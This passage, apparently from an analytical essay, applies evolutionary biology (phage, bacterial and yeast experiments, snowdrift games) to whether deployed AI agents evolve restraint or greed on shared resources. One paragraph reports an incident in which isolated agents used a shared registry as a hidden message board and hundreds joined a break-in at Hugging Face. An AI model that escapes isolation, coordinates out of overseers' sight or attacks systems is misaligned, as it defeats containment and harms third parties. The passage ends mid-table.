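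A program's long-term success also depends on the successors it designs. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If each program starts with one unit, A's line grows to 3 units in the first generation and stays there. B's line grows to 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.375 units, so it overtakes A's in the third generation and keeps growing, even though A itself has twice B's fitness.

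Harris's main result is that fitness rises if every program has at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy of itself, meaning one that has the same fitness and produces only further copies like itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it. Locked copies preserve a good design even if all its other descendants are worse.

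This supports Boudry and Friederich up to a point. People who control computing power can steer evolution without designing anything, provided good designs survive. But they get more of what they reward, which may not be what they want. If one bad program could cause a catastrophe, it would not be enough for almost all programs to be good. And if fitness has no upper limit, very unfit programs can remain a large share of the population.

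Harris's theory leaves out interactions between AI systems, so a program's fitness does not depend on what the other programs do. The theory therefore cannot represent a shared resource, where an agent that does well among restrained agents may do badly among greedy ones.

### Breeders who share a resource

Suppose four companies each breed an agent for the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues. Each company can choose a restrained agent or one that takes twice as much, and cares only about how much its own agent collects over twenty rounds. If no company changes its choice during the game, the totals are as follows.

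| Heavy users | Collected by each heavy user | Collected by each restrained user | Collected by all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 160 |
| One | 46 | 23 | 115 |
| Two | 12.5 | 6.2 | 37 |

If all four agents are restrained, any company can raise its total from 40 to 46 by switching to a heavy user. The new agent is fully domesticated and does exactly what the company wants, but it exploits what the other three leave. Human control over copying does not prevent exploitation here, because most of the harm falls on companies other than the one choosing the agent.

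A second company has less reason to switch to a heavy user. Two heavy users ruin the stock, so the company would collect only 12.5 units instead of 23. Careful breeders might therefore stop at one heavy user. But if the second company tested its agents for eight rounds or fewer, the heavy user would still collect more, and the company would choose it.

A single company that owned all four agents would choose restraint, like a player with the whole stock to itself. Müller and colleagues want central control over AI copying for other reasons, but such control could also protect shared resources if overusing them harmed whoever held it. It would not necessarily protect everyone else. A single owner of every crawler would want websites to keep running so it could use them next year, but it might leave no capacity for human visitors.

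Customers could in principle select for restraint by refusing to use exploitative agents. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Lo and Zhao show why they might not. In their model, an aligned AI system spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. If the benefits of a healthier human population reach all AI systems equally, a system gains no advantage over its rivals by helping people. Helping can still give it an advantage if related systems tend to fail together, for example because they share computers, and people then restore mainly those that have helped them.

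This works only if the systems still depend on people to restore them and people can tell which systems have helped. Telling them apart takes effort but benefits everybody, including those who made no effort, so it is a public good that people may leave to others. As fewer people make the effort, AI systems have less reason to help, which makes the effort less worthwhile.

The same problem arises when a customer chooses a crawler. A restrained one gives the customer less data, or takes longer to collect it, while everyone who uses the websites shares the benefit. The customer also has to find out which crawlers are restrained, when every maker has good reason to say that its own is.

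## Are AI systems selected in small separate groups or in one large pool?

Customers would have more reason to choose restrained agents if the damage from overuse fell mainly on overusers and others like them. That can happen when systems compete in small, separate groups, but it hardly happens when everyone draws on one large pool. Hendrycks's prediction fits the large pool and the models of prudent predators fit the separate groups, so the likely outcome depends on which of the two real deployments resemble. Biologists have tested the effect of separation directly, using viruses that infect bacteria.

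### Viruses moved between wells

In 2006, Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment with *E. coli* bacteria and T4, a virus that kills them. They kept both in a large network of small wells and moved samples between wells. In one treatment, samples went only to nearby wells, and in the other they could go to any well.

A prudent type of virus dominated when movement was local, and a rapacious type evolved when it was not. The rapacious type displaced the prudent one in a well that contained both, but the prudent type produced more viruses when it had a well to itself. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, explain that rapacious viruses enter and leave their hosts quickly and so wipe out the bacteria they need. Local movement keeps the two types apart most of the time, so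 the prudent type benefits from its higher output.

Eshelman and colleagues traced the rapacious type to mutations in a single gene and found more of these mutants where viruses could move anywhere. One type had therefore displaced the other. Researchers cannot tell from server logs whether the same has happened among disguised crawlers.

Complete isolation would not have helped either type, because the virus tends to kill off the bacteria in a well and both species survive only by recolonising empty wells. They need enough movement between wells to do this, but too much makes the populations in all the wells crash together.

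### Neighbours and a penalty

Separation rewards restraint only if overuse also does some harm. Nahum, Harding and Kerr tested this with three strains of *E. coli* in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*. One strain produces a poison, one is sensitive to it, and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If resistant cells grow too fast, they eliminate nearby producers, which had been keeping the sensitive strain away. The sensitive strain then moves in and displaces the resistant cells.

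The experiment ran for 36 rounds of 12 hours. After each round, every well had a one-in-three chance of receiving cells from another well, either a direct neighbour or any well in the network. The resistant strain ended up least competitive when movement was local and all three strains were present. It became significantly more competitive when cells could move anywhere, and also when movement was local but the strain lived alone and growing fast carried no penalty.

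In simulations, shuffling the wells that held only resistant cells also removed the effect. A faster mutant also spread more slowly through a divided population, which explained part of the short-run difference. Because the comparison is between treatments, the resistant strain may have failed to speed up under local movement rather than slowed down.

### A virus that can wait

*Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* (Berngruber, Lion and Gandon, 2015) measured the effect of separation in a different virus, lambda. When lambda infects a bacterium, it can kill the cell and release new viruses, or it can insert itself into the cell's genome and be inherited each time the cell divides. A cell that carries the virus this way is immune to further infection. Ordinary lambda kills about 40 percent of the cells it infects, while the mutant λcI857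 kills 96 percent.

The researchers spread uninfected bacteria on plates and used needles to add equal numbers of cells infected with each strain, in spots about 4 millimetres apart. They left some plates undisturbed and rolled small steel beads over the others for 30 seconds, for 24 hours, or for 24 hours on a wet surface. They transferred the bacteria to a fresh plate each day for three days.

During the first day on undisturbed plates, the ratio of the mutant to ordinary lambda fell about a hundredfold, and the mutant went from half of the infections to about 1 percent. On the wet, fully mixed plates, the ratio rose about fivefold, and the mutant reached about 83 percent. Mixing therefore raised the mutant's relative success about 500-fold.

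Two results fit the expected pattern less closely. The researchers' model predicts that the mutant will gain an early advantage at every level of mixing, because many cells are still uninfected. On the undisturbed plates, any such advantage had ended by the first measurement. On plates disturbed for only 30 seconds, the mutant became more successful with each transfer, so the effect of occasional mixing may build up over time.

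The model also predicts that restrained strains will win at every level of mixing once uninfected cells run short. The plate experiment could not test this because the bacteria stopped growing too soon. But Berngruber and colleagues had already found it in well-mixed cultures, so a shortage of uninfected cells can favour a virus that spares its host even without separation.

Scarce hosts don't always favour restraint, though. *Social Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán, 2020) describes a virus of another bacterium in which spatial structure made a difference only when hosts were plentiful. When hosts were scarce, the types that exploited them fastest won regardless of structure, probably because several viruses end up competing in the same cell. Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues even found that parasites exploited their hosts faster when they nearly always shared them with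 their own kind. Unrelated parasites may spend part of their effort fighting one another, which leaves less for exploiting the host.

Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) complain in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* that experiments in this field seldom measure the traits that the models describe. The experiments are still good evidence that separation can decide which type wins, but the factor of 500 comes from one virus on one kind of plate, and there is no reason to expect a similar number for software.

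### Three questions about a deployment

Applying this to AI requires knowing how many independent agents draw on a resource, how much an agent harms its own lineage by depleting that resource, and how fast a winning configuration spreads to other groups.

Agents are independent here if they are chosen separately, so fifty agents that one company sets up and replaces together count as one user. Suppose an agent can finish one extra job by calling a service more often, but the strain makes the users lose ten jobs between them. If four independent agents share the service equally, the heavy user loses 2.5 jobs, which is more than it gains. If a thousand share it, the heavy user loses only a hundredth of a job, so it comes out ahead.

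Selection penalises a lineage for depleting a shared service only if its rivals suffer less from the depletion. When a service slows down equally for everyone, restrained configurations lose as many jobs as greedy ones, and the greedy ones keep their advantage. Restraint therefore depends on assortment, which means that restrained agents share services with other restrained agents more often than greedy agents do. Suppose a restrained agent gives up one job and saves ten for the others that share its service. If 60 percent of a restrained agent's companions are restrained, and 45 percent of a greedy agent's, the restrained agent receives 1.5 more jobs from its companions than the greedy one does, which outweighs the job it gave up. In this example, restraint spreads if the two percentages differ by more than ten points. In one well-mixed pool the difference is zero, so restraint loses however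 many jobs it saves for others.

The speed of copying matters because heavy use brings higher returns at first. In the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues, two heavy users in a group of four ruin the stock. But after three rounds each of them has collected 8.2 units, while a player in a fully restrained group has collected 6. The heavy users stay ahead until the fifth round, and by the tenth they have 12 units while the restrained player has 20. If users in other groups copy the leaders after three rounds, heavy use will have spread before its harm becomes visible.

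The outcome also depends on whether people copy individual agents or whole groups. A single heavy user among three restrained players does better over the full game than anyone in a fully restrained group, so people choosing the best individual would copy the heavy user. People choosing the best group would copy the restrained one, where players average 40 units instead of 29. Separate groups therefore do little to favour restraint if people copy the most successful individuals from them.

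Groups of AI systems that look separate may still be connected. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents each worked on a cybersecurity task in an isolated computing environment. The agents discovered an internal software registry that all of them could reach, and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident involved communication rather than selection, but a successful method could spread between groups by the same route.

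### A private pool and a public service

Two invented cases show how different the answers can be.

| | A company's own database | A public web service |
|---|---|---|
| Independent users | One company, or a few teams within it | Thousands of owners who do not know one another |
| Who suffers from overuse | The company's own agents and staff | Everyone who uses the service |
| How a winning configuration spreads | Inside the company first, and outside only if someone publishes it | To anyone who finds it online |

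In the first case, an accounting firm runs 200 agents that all query its database. Someone writes a prompt that makes an agent query five times as often. That agent finishes sooner, so the firm gives the prompt to all 200, and the database becomes very slow. The firm can see what happened and go back to the old prompt. If it doesn't, its customers may leave for a firm whose agents limit their queries.

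An agent that spreads only when its firm grows resembles a virus that spreads only when its host divides. Cressler and colleagues find that experiments and comparisons between species strongly support the prediction that parasites passed from parent to offspring evolve to do less harm. By the same reasoning, private pools would favour the evolution of restraint.

A firm that limits the load on its own database is only being thrifty. Limiting the load becomes restraint when ten teams within the firm each choose their own prompts and a manager rewards whichever team finishes first. The database is then a common-pool resource with ten independent users, and a prompt that overuses it can spread from team to team even though one company owns everything. Private ownership helps only if someone judges the teams' combined use of the database.

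In the second case, the 200 agents belong to 200 people and look up prices on a public website that also serves thousands of others. One person writes a prompt that makes an agent retry failed requests immediately, so it gets answers sooner. The person posts the prompt online, and within a week people everywhere are using it. The website slows down equally for users of the old and new prompts. As in the basic model of Lion and Boots, quick recovery also limits what restrained agents gain from having restrained neighbours.

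A ban could change this if it targeted the right agents, unlike SourceHut's block on whole cloud providers. If a website could recognise the new prompt and block only the agents using it, the ban would harm the lineage that caused the problem. Without a targeted penalty of this kind, selection on a public service should favour exploitation.

Many deployments combine the two cases. The accounting firm may own its database but rent the computers that run its agents from a cloud provider with thousands of other customers. Its agents could then evolve to limit their use of the database but overuse the rented machines.

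### Are copies of one model clones?

AI systems seem to have one advantage over animals because a developer can run a million instances of the same model. If the instances were clones with identical interests, almost any group of them would be perfectly assorted, and kin selection would favour restraint even on a public service.

But agents that run on the same model can still differ in the trait that determines how much they use, which is what matters here. The prudent and rapacious forms of T4 can differ by a mutation in a single gene, and sharing the rest of their genome did not stop one from displacing the other. Similarly, one agent may be prompted to stay below a request limit while another on the same model is prompted to finish the task however many requests it takes. If users copy prompts, the second prompt can spread and displace the first.

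Copies of the same model can also compete because they serve different users. Two agents with the same model and prompt may serve two people who want the same concert ticket. If each user keeps or drops an agent based only on what it does for that user, one agent's success does not help the other. The model's developer has a stake in both, but may not see that its agents are ruining a website, or may lose nothing if they do.

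The case for treating copies as clones is strongest when somebody selects a lineage as a whole. If customers abandon a model because its agents keep overloading services, every instance loses, including the restrained ones. Even then, a prompt that makes agents greedy could spread within the lineage while the model survives, like the mutant particles in Lewontin's mould.

Identical copies can also use a resource badly even when their interests don't conflict. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) points out that agents built from the same model may read a shared message the same way, which links decisions that would otherwise be separate. In the experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that shared evidence about a recovered service concentrated on the same options and left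 capacity unused elsewhere. Showing them how many others were competing did not solve the problem.

A mix of different models is not always better, however. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a single resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they have. When the resource was scarce, mixing models and letting agents learn individually made dangerous overload more common. When it was plentiful, the same two factors reduced overload almost to zero. Sparing a single scarce resource requires enough agents to stay away, whereas spreading out over several resources requires agents to act differently from one another. In both tasks, agents that behave similarly do not necessarily have a common interest.

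### Selection for long-run growth

Selection can also act on a lineage over many generations, and the type that does best in most generations may not be the one that lasts. Brennan and colleagues model a lineage as a population of copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model family or successive versions of a configuration. In each generation, every copy either completes its task or follows a rule that gets in the way. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action each produce *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

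Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. A copy that always completes its task is rewarded 80 percent of the time, which is the best a single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, which happens after five generations on average.

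If a share *f* of the copies completes the task, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf* in a generation that rewards the task and *m*(1 − *f*) in one that rewards the rule. Its long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

0.8 log(*mf*) + 0.2 log(*m*(1 − *f*))

A lineage grows fastest when *f* is 0.8, which means it divides its copies in the same proportion as the environment divides its rewards. It then grows by a factor of about 0.61*m* per generation, compared with 0.5*m* for a lineage that splits its copies evenly. A copy in the fastest-growing lineage is right only 68 percent of the time.

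Selection can change a population's average value of *f* even if no agent learns anything. If many lineages have fixed values of *f* spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after ten generations, eight of which reward the task, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because some lineages have grown more than others. But if no lineage ever observes the rule, selection cannot make observing it more common.

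The result depends on how much of the risk the copies share. If each copy were judged independently, for instance by its own customer, a large lineage would always have some survivors, and completing the task every time would be best. If all copies share a single judgment in half the generations, completing the task 88 percent of the time is best.

Penalties must also be severe to make any copies hold back. If copies that break the rule keep a tenth of their usual offspring, the best share of rule-breakers rises to 89 percent. If they keep a fifth or more, the lineage grows fastest when no copies follow the rule. An overload that halves an agent's output for a day would be far too mild.

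These results do not yet apply to a lineage that exhausts its own resource. In the model, the agents' behaviour does not affect which action the environment rewards, whereas overusing a resource makes bad generations more likely. The principle of long-run growth still applies. In another invented example, a greedy lineage triples in each of four generations, then exhausts its resource and shrinks to 1 percent of its size in the fifth, while a restrained lineage grows by half in every generation.

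| After five generations | Greedy lineage, relative to its starting size | Restrained lineage, relative to its starting size |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own pool | 0.81 | 7.6 |
| Both share one pool, and both crash | 0.81 | 0.05 |

When each lineage has its own pool, the restrained lineage wins, even though the greedy lineage has a higher average growth factor (2.4 versus 1.5). In a shared pool, the greedy lineage wins by sixteen to one, although both lineages end up smaller than they started. If the greedy lineage can move to a fresh pool after the fourth generation, it has already multiplied 81-fold and leaves the ruined pool to others. Selection for long-run growth therefore favours restraint only in a lineage that cannot escape the damage it does.

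Testing can hide this damage too. Brennan and colleagues show that a sandbox (a test environment) favours lineages that always put the task first when its automatic scorer checks only whether agents finish their tasks. A developer who picks agents on a test server that never runs short of capacity would likewise select for greed. It is not yet known whether real language models follow the model's predictions, and Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to find out.

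### What to measure

Operators could start by counting independent users, grouping requests by owner and configuration and checking how much seemingly separate agents act together. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), which covers 43 runs of agents competing for limited capacity, calculates an effective diversity from the correlations between agents' choices. A hundred agents that always make their requests at the same moment are closer to one user than to a hundred, but they may still have a hundred owners, so correlation alone can't show that they share an interest.

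The same work measures each agent's overload contribution rate, the fraction of rounds in which the agent tried to use the resource while it was overloaded. This would help find agents that keep trying to use the resource when they should stop. It is a crude measure of greed, because an agent that makes one small request during an overload would score the same as one that makes a thousand. It also does not show who suffers from the overload.

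One could find out by comparing the companions of greedy and restrained agents. If 40 percent of a greedy agent's companions are restrained and 42 percent of a restrained agent's are, the difference, called assortment, is only 0.02. Restraint can then spread only if it saves others more than fifty times what the restrained agent gives up. With records of which configurations grew, one could then use the Price equation to separate the change within pools from the change between them.

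An experiment would be more convincing, because agents with similar configurations may end up on the same service for other reasons. A cloud provider could randomly assign customers' agents to servers where all the agents have the same configuration or to servers with a mix, then check which configurations customers still use some months later. This would closely resemble moving viruses between wells.

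To judge the speed of copying, researchers need to measure how long a successful configuration takes to reach users of other pools and how long its overuse takes to reduce its own success. If spreading takes a week and the decline takes three months, separate pools will not protect restraint. The ancestry records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep would provide much of the data for measuring the spread.

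Averages over a whole market could be misleading. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* shows that random differences between local host populations, such as in how much hosts move or how many the area can support, always favour more harmful pathogens. If something similar holds for AI, a market with a few huge services and many tiny ones would favour restraint less than its average pool suggests. Capacity also needs to be measured for each pool, because *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* finds that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm.

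Calculating assortment requires data from both the website's operator and the developer, and combining their records may be the hardest part. The operator sees the requests but usually not the prompts behind them, while the developer may see the prompts but not who else is using the website.

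## Do cheaters take over, coexist or bring collapse?

Records of this kind could show that heavy users are gaining on restrained ones, but not how the competition will end. Heavy users may displace the others, settle into a stable mixture with them or ruin the resource for everybody. Microbiologists have produced all three outcomes in the laboratory, where they can follow a population for dozens of generations within weeks. Most of their experiments involve public goods, such as an enzyme that some cells make and all can use. Experiments on cells that differ in how efficiently they use food are the closest match to overusing a common pool.

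### One founder or two

Bacteria need iron, but most of the iron around them is in a form they cannot absorb. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, releases molecules called siderophores that bind iron so that cells can take it up. Nearby cells that make no siderophores can use them too. In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling had a strain that makes the main siderophore compete with a mutant that does not.

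Initial tests confirmed that the mutant was a cheater. Where iron was plentiful and siderophores were useless, the mutant outgrew the producer, so making siderophores reduces growth. Where iron was scarce, the mutant grew to higher densities with producers than without them.

Each population then started with equal numbers of both types, spread over 12 tubes. The researchers founded each tube with either one clone or two. To choose founders for the next round, they either pooled all the tubes and picked at random, so that productive tubes supplied more founders, or took the same number from every tube. They ran each of the four combinations four times, for about 42 generations.

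Producers increased in only one combination, in which each tube had a single clone and productive tubes supplied more founders. Cheaters increased in two, and one showed no significant change. Keeping the types apart was not enough, because the better growth of producer tubes makes no difference if every tube supplies the same number of founders. Similarly, a company that kept restrained and greedy agents in separate teams might see no increase in restraint if it gave every team the same budget the following year regardless of performance.

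Kin selection theory can explain this. Helping a relative is worth less if the relative's extra offspring take the places of other relatives. If all competition is between neighbours, no degree of relatedness is high enough to favour costly help.

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) tried a wider range of mixtures. They engineered *E. coli* to make a molecule that passes from cell to cell and switches on resistance to an antibiotic. A second strain responds to the molecule but does not make it. The researchers mixed the two strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to all producers, and grew them in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours.

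Non-producers grew faster in every mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew larger. When the researchers pooled the ten mixtures that contained both strains, the producers' overall share had risen by about 10 percentage points. These living cells showed the same pattern as the two-group example used earlier to explain the Price equation.

They had made these groups unequal on purpose, so they next tested whether chance could also make groups unequal. They diluted an even mixture until only a few cells landed in each of 288 wells. Producers gained overall if the average number of founding cells per well was small enough. A well founded by a single cell contains only one type. Such wells make up 58 percent of occupied wells when the average is one cell per well, but only 3 percent when the average is five.

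Repeating the dilution over several rounds raised the share of producers from 10 percent to more than 95 percent. So producers could spread even when they started out rare, unlike the timid mice in Maynard Smith's haystacks, which had to be common at the start. A small firm that sets up all its agents from one configuration resembles a well with a single founder.

However, the producers lose their advantage if the cultures grow until they run out of food, because those that began with 20 percent producers then end up about as large as those that began with 80 percent. Chuang and colleagues also had to break up the groups and form new ones in every round.

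### Fast eaters and efficient eaters

Restraint concerns what cells take, rather than products they make, such as siderophores. Cells use food to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their activity. Yeast gets 32 molecules of ATP from a molecule of glucose by respiration but only 2 by fermentation, according to *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* (2013). Fermentation nevertheless lets cells grow faster when sugar is plentiful. Bachmann, Bruggeman and colleagues (2016), in *Public goods and metabolic strategies*, explain that respiration then requires more protein for the energy it provides.

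When cells share a supply of sugar, one that respires gets more energy from each molecule, but its faster neighbours will eat most of the supply. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of ATP-Producing Pathways*, described slow, efficient growth as cooperative resource use. They argued from simulations and biochemical observations that it could evolve in spatially structured populations. Kreft (2004) made a similar case in *Biofilms promote altruism* for bacteria that live in dense films on surfaces.

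The ordinary form of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* gets 2 ATP per glucose when sugar is abundant. A mutant that lacks one enzyme gets 3 but grows more slowly. *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies* (2013) compared growth in a shared liquid with growth in tiny separate droplets. Fast growers have the advantage in the shared liquid, but the efficient mutant became more common in the droplets with each transfer to fresh medium.

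Each droplet begins with one cell and rarely ends with more than a hundred. A faster mutant is very unlikely to arise in such a small population, and a cell's descendants have the food to themselves. When the food runs out, the researchers break up the droplets and put the cells into new ones. An efficient cell leaves more descendants to found the next round. *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* (2023) reports that a newer droplet method also favours efficient strains.

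An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A fast cell doubles every hour and makes 2 new cells from each unit of food. An efficient cell takes 1.5 hours to double but makes 3 from each unit. Each droplet contains 30 units of food, and the flask contains 60.

| | Fast cells at the end | Efficient cells at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell of each type, in separate droplets | 61 | 91 | 152 |
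| One cell of each type, in the same flask | 107 | 22 | 129 |

After ten rounds in droplets, efficient cells would make up about 98 percent of the population. In the flask, they fall from half to 17 percent in one round, and the population gets less growth from its food.

The efficient cell behaves the same way in the flask and in a droplet, but it shows restraint only in the flask, where it would get more food by eating faster and what it leaves goes to others. In a droplet, it is simply saving food for its own descendants. Dividing the food among droplets therefore changes which cells succeed without requiring any of them to make a sacrifice.

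These experiments differ importantly from the common-pool game of Willis and colleagues in that fast eaters waste food without reducing what the next generation will get. The sugar in a flask does not grow back, and the researchers supply fresh medium after each round, however wasteful the cells have been.

### Why cheaters may not win completely

Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on table sugar by making invertase, an enzyme that splits it. The producer keeps only about 1 percent of the resulting glucose, and the rest drifts away to other cells. In 2009, Jeff Gore and two colleagues grew producers together with a strain that makes no invertase. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (2013) reports that in most cases the two settled into a stable mixture.

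One percent is enough because it matters most when producers are rare. If almost every cell is a cheater, there is hardly any glucose in the medium, and a producer's 1 percent is more than its neighbours get. Glucose is plentiful for all when almost every cell is a producer, and making the enzyme is then just a burden, so each type does better when it is rare.

Game theorists call this a snowdrift game. Two drivers are stuck behind the same snowdrift. Suppose each gains 10 points if the road is cleared, and the shovelling takes away 4 points in total. If both shovel, they split the 4 and end up with 8 each. If only one shovels, that driver gets 6 and the idle one gets 10. If neither does, both get nothing, so a driver does better to shovel when the other won't.

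If drivers meet at random, shovellers and idlers do equally well when 75 percent of drivers shovel. Everyone then averages 7.5, slightly less than the 8 they would get if everybody shovelled. In the public goods game described earlier, by contrast, a contributor always gets back less than it puts in, and contributors have no advantage when rare. By the test used to tell restraint from thrift, a rare yeast producer makes no sacrifice.

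The share of producers depends on conditions. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, found that producers settled at about 9 percent in shaken liquid cultures. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, estimated that producers on agar plates would settle at about 38 percent if the types were well mixed and 46 percent if they were not. Producers on the less mixed plates got more of the glucose that producers released.

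Producers should also do better if they keep more of the sugar, and *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation in a microbial population* (2024) reports that they do.

A third type can protect cooperators even in a well-mixed culture. *Presence of a loner strain maintains cooperation and diversity in well-mixed bacterial communities* (2016) describes a *Pseudomonas* strain with its own siderophore, which the cooperator and cheater strains cannot use. When iron is scarce, the cheater beats the cooperator, the loner beats the cheater, and the cooperator beats the loner. If cheaters become common, loners replace them, and cooperators can then replace the loners. An AI agent that works from its own copy of a database would be a kind of loner, because greedy agents could not slow it down.

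It is uncertain how common such cheating is outside the laboratory. MacLean and colleagues write that about 10 percent of yeast strains make no invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats for *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, and all of them made the enzyme. Bozdag and Greig suggest that differences between yeasts may reflect how much sugar is available locally rather than a contest between cooperators and cheaters.

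The evidence for iron is stronger. *Siderophore cheating and cheating resistance shape competition for iron* (Butaitė, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2017) found that bacteria making little or no siderophore live alongside producers in many natural communities. The non-producers have receptors for several kinds of siderophore made by others. Different producers make different kinds, so a cheater cannot exploit a producer if it lacks the receptor for that producer's siderophore.

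### When some cheating helps

In the snowdrift game, the group does best if everyone shovels. MacLean and colleagues found an exception in yeast. Cultures that mixed producers and non-producers of invertase, the enzyme that splits table sugar, ended up with more cells than cultures of producers alone. The experiments confirmed that making invertase is a burden, since non-producers had a 4 percent advantage when there was no table sugar to split, and that the enzyme is useful, since pure producers grew about 20 percent faster on table sugar than pure non-producers.

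Their mathematical model suggests two reasons. Yeast uses glucose inefficiently when it is plentiful, so a culture of only producers wastes some of what it releases. Producers also adjust their output to the glucose around them rather than to how much sugar is left to split, so they keep producing after the sugar has been split.

Gore, who was not involved in the study, pointed out in The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group* that the most productive mixture of producers and cheaters might not last if the two grow at different rates. MacLean and colleagues partly answer this with a model in which selection leads to a mixture that does better than pure producers but worse than the best possible mixture.

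AI agents could also produce too much of a public good. If ten agents find the same fault in a free program and each writes its own repair, nine repairs are wasted, and it would have been better for some agents to wait. This does not justify overusing a busy server, where each extra request makes things worse for others. Heavy use of a common pool can help only if capacity would otherwise go unused.

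### A healthy population that cannot take a shock

Coexistence can also hide a danger, because a population with cheaters can stay nearly as large while its producers become scarce. Sanchez and Gore grew yeast in small wells and moved 1/667 of each culture to fresh medium every day. Pure producers levelled off at 59,600 cells per microlitre. Mixtures with cheaters reached 57,800, but only about 5,000 of those cells were producers.

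The number of producers matters because the cells need one another's glucose to grow quickly. A culture that starts the day with too few producers grows too slowly to make up for the next dilution, and it eventually dies out. Sanchez and Gore once diluted six pure and six mixed cultures 32,000-fold instead of the usual 667-fold. By their figures, that would leave about 370 producers in each pure culture and about 30 in each mixed one. All the pure cultures recovered, and all the mixed ones died out.

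They then made conditions permanently worse by raising the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold. When they did this in one step, all six pure cultures survived but only one of the six mixed cultures did. When they first kept the cultures at 1,333-fold for ten days, all twelve survived. Sparser cultures contain less shared glucose, which favours producers, so a gradual change gives selection time to raise the producers' share before conditions get worse.

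With only six cultures of each kind, the exact survival rates are uncertain, but Sanchez and Gore repeated the shock at ten strengths and found that mixed cultures could withstand only about a fifth as much dilution. In an experiment with 60 cultures, they also found that producers became more common in populations that were dying out, so a rising share of cooperators is not always a sign of recovery. So little shared glucose was left that the 1 percent producers kept for themselves gave them an advantage, but not enough glucose to survive.

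Public goods that software depends on could have the same weakness. For example, thousands of AI agents might use a free program that five people and a few agents maintain. The program could work as well as ever while it gains users and loses maintainers, until something urgent needs fixing and too few maintainers are left to fix it. Counting active maintainers might give some warning, but counting users or measuring how well the program runs would not.

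Producers can respond to cheaters by making more of the public good. *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve despite challenges from exploitative non-producers* (2024) found that cells that made more invertase evolved and persisted. In separate tests, producers engineered to make extra invertase substantially protected populations against the effects of non-producers. Producers engineered to capture more sugar helped growth slightly but gave no significant protection. So keeping more of a public good may help cooperators compete without protecting the population from cheaters.

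### Cheaters that destroy themselves

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* provides the clearest cases of cheaters causing extinction. When its food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, and a small minority turn into hardy spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) describes mutants that produce few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with cooperators. The mutants therefore become more common each time the population starves. But a mound full of mutants makes few spores, so hardly any cells may survive to regrow the population when food returns.

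In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported that some of several such cheaters persisted alongside cooperators. Others became so common that they drove themselves, and sometimes the whole population, extinct.

Yeast producers have an advantage when they are rare, which usually stops cheaters before they ruin the culture. The *Myxococcus* mutants could keep spreading until it was too late to prevent extinction. Whether cheating ends in coexistence or extinction depends partly on whether cooperators start to do better soon enough as they become scarce.

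Cooperators can also evolve defences. According to *The Limits of Our Explanation* (2024), a *Myxococcus* strain evolved to suppress one kind of cheater after long exposure to it, probably by releasing an inhibiting substance. *Pseudomonas* cooperators have a similar defence against some cheaters, making cyanide that those cheaters cannot break down.

Extinction in one group may save cooperation elsewhere. *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* (2017) studied engineered bacteria whose public good protects them from being killed. When cheaters spread, the population collapsed, but the collapse increased the differences between groups. Groups that happened to contain more cooperators could then recover and spread. Chuang and colleagues had to dilute their cultures to create such differences, but here they arose without that step. As with Gilpin's predators,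 this works only if the groups are separate and some of them survive.

### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a population evolves in a way that leads to its own extinction. This can happen because selection depends only on how well individuals do relative to their rivals, so a trait can keep spreading even as every individual becomes worse off.

The common-pool game of Willis and colleagues shows how this could happen. Heavy users always take twice as much as restrained ones. Suppose there are many players, they copy whoever is doing better, and the stock has time to settle after each change. In the table, a restrained user takes 1 unit per round when everyone holds back.

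| Share of heavy users | Stock, compared with full | Taken by a restrained user | Taken by a heavy user |
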